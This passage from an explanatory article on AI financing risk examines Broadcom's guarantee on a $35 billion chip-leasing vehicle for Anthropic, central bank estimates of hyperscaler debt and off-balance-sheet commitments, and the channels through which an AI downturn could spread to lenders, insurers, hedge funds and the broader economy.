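The SPV uses the borrowed money to buy chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic must pay rent, which goes toward repaying the lenders, but it does not report the $35 billion as its own debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the chips. If they sell for less than the SPV still owes, Broadcom has promised to make up the difference.

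Because of Broadcom's guarantee, the senior lenders could charge an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt. The junior lenders depend on the chips' resale value, which is hard to predict because faster chips replace the leading ones every two or three years and the market for used chips has little history. Broadcom presumably agreed to the guarantee because it helped sell many chips.

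How much the guarantee costs Broadcom depends on why Anthropic stops paying. In an example with invented amounts, Anthropic stops after two years, when the SPV owes $16 billion to senior lenders and $5 billion to junior ones. The example assumes the guarantee covers only the senior lenders, as Hepp describes.

| Billions of dollars | Only Anthropic stops paying | Several AI companies stop paying |
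|---|---|---|
| The chips sell for | 18 | 7 |
| Senior lenders receive from the sale | 16 | 7 |
| Senior lenders receive from Broadcom | 0 | 9 |
| Junior lenders receive | 2 | 0 |
| Junior lenders lose | 3 | 5 |

If Anthropic fails because a competitor has taken its customers, the competitor will probably want the chips, and Broadcom will pay nothing. If demand for AI has collapsed instead, other companies will be selling their chips too, the price will drop, and Broadcom will have to find $9 billion just as its own customers are canceling orders. Traders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is most likely to owe money when it is least able to pay.

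The effect on the senior lenders can be large. If Anthropic has a 10% chance of failing and Broadcom a 2% chance, and the two events are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.2%. But if Broadcom's chance of failing rises to 20% in the conditions that would cause Anthropic to fail, the chance that both fail is 2%. A lender who accepts an interest rate close to Broadcom's own may be overlooking this link.

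Hepp compared Broadcom's position with that of the bond insurers before the 2008 crisis, which guaranteed large amounts of mortgage-related debt and had to pay on much of it at once. The comparison is right about the timing but rather harsh on Broadcom, which also earns money from networking equipment and software, whereas the bond insurers did little except sell guarantees. Still, $35 billion is more than twice what Broadcom raised from bonds in all of 2025. In October 2026, insuring Broadcom's debt against default cost two and a half times as much as insuring Microsoft's.

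The Fed says chipmakers often give such guarantees. Broadcom and Nvidia are among its seven companies, so the $2 trillion in its table includes their guarantees. Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that large cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and computing start-ups, which spend the money on chips and computing from the same investors. Barr said that these investments were small for the suppliers but essential for the companies receiving them, which would eventually need paying customers instead.

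### The $4 trillion and $10 trillion figures

On November 26, the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion, an even larger figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

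Most of the Bank of England's $4 trillion is also in the Fed's $3 trillion. Five of the companies are on both lists, and the Bank of England included debt while the Fed counted it separately. Adding the seven companies' $800 billion of debt to the Fed's $3 trillion gives $3.8 trillion, very close to the Bank of England's figure. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that the $4 trillion measures potential exposure, not losses. Much of it is rent and other payments for things the companies plan to use.

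The two central banks seem to disagree more about the bond market. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of the investment-grade total, while the Fed put advanced computing's share at 31%. Both can be right because they counted different borrowers. The Bank of England compared six companies with all investment-grade borrowers worldwide, which implies total sales of about $3.8 trillion. The Fed counted many more technology borrowers and left banks and other financial companies out of the total. The $305 billion is probably too low. The five usual hyperscalers had sold $296 billion by early November, and SpaceX's $25 billion brings the six companies to $321 billion.

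The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thought that AI investment might be raising interest rates around the world by increasing demand for capital. Slok had made a similar argument in January.

The BIS found that most hyperscaler bonds had maturities of more than five years, which means the companies do not need to refinance soon but gives bondholders less protection. In off-balance-sheet deals, a hyperscaler may commit to buying a set amount of computing capacity from the special-purpose vehicle instead of signing a lease.

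The largest figure is a spending forecast by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University. He projected that the AI build-out would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That is a larger share of the economy than railroads, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. Barr said that the cloud companies had not yet passed the telecoms' cumulative capital spending and debt, but he was looking at what companies had spent so far, and most of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion is still to come.

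The share of the $10.3 trillion that companies borrow will matter more for lenders than the total. If companies borrowed a quarter of it, lenders would lend almost $2.6 trillion over eight years, well over twice the $1.07 trillion on Hepp's map. His loss estimates could therefore look small by 2030 even if he is right about 2026.

### How losses could reach the wider economy

Zandi's warning covered both the financial system and the wider economy, but the evidence for the two is quite different. A default hurts the lenders first. Private credit funds that have lost money have less to lend to other businesses, and banks that finance the funds may become more cautious. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) similarly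 found that European banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but it warned that they could suffer through their links to funds and other nonbank firms.

Life insurers are a bigger concern because they are still highly leveraged, according to the Fed. An insurer with $100 of investments and $8 of capital loses more than a third of its capital if the investments fall by 3%. It can usually wait for prices to recover, unless its customers withdraw their money.

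Falling bond prices can cause losses even if no company defaults. *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, by the insurer Allianz, estimates how much spreads would widen using a model of "distance to default", which measures how far a company's value can fall, relative to its normal ups and downs, before it can no longer cover its debts. If share prices fell by 10%, their volatility rose by 10 percentage points and technology companies' debt grew by 50%, spreads would widen by only about 20 basis points. Counting leases worth 150% of the companies' debt would add another 10 basis points.

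The 20-basis-point rise in spreads in Allianz's model would lower the price of a 30-year bond by about 3%. If every hyperscaler bond on Hepp's map had a 30-year maturity, the holders would lose about $15 billion. But the spread on Meta's longest new bonds widened by almost 90 basis points between April and November 2026, more than four times the rise in the model. The model probably makes the bonds look too stable, because it leaves out the effect of so many new bonds being sold. Larger price falls could also affect others besides the bondholders. The Fed warned in its May chapter that if higher interest rates reduced the value of fixed-rate assets, financial firms could lend less.

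A fall in share prices would destroy far more wealth than credit losses would. If households spend three cents less for every dollar they lose, a $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP. That is at least twice Hepp's highest estimate of credit losses, and it could happen without any company defaulting. The true effect could be smaller, since foreigners own some of the shares.

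A fall in share prices could also threaten the financial system through hedge funds. Their borrowing reached the highest level since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it. These funds may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further and forces others to sell. They may sell assets other than AI shares. The Bank of England warned that investors could sell government bonds to cover their losses, and sales by hedge funds had already contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

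Markets had a partial test in mid-November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. That was around a third of Hepp's assumed shock, although not all of the companies depend on AI. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets, and share prices partly recovered. A fall three times as large that lasted for a year would be a much harder test, because companies such as CoreWeave would have to refinance before prices recovered.

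A cut in investment could hurt the economy even if the financial system held up. Van Nieuwerburgh projects investment averaging about $1.3 trillion a year. If companies built half as much, they would spend roughly $640 billion less each year, or 1.8% of US GDP. Part of the loss would fall on foreign chip factories, but American construction firms, equipment makers and power companies would lose business too. Barr expected disappointing returns on AI to slow growth through weaker investment and lower spending by consumers and businesses.

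Holders of hyperscaler bonds might even benefit from a cut in capital expenditure. If Alphabet had halved its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow would have been about $16.7 billion instead of minus $9 billion, and it would have needed to borrow less. The developers, chipmakers and start-ups that were counting on Alphabet's money would have been worse off, and so would the funds that had lent to them.
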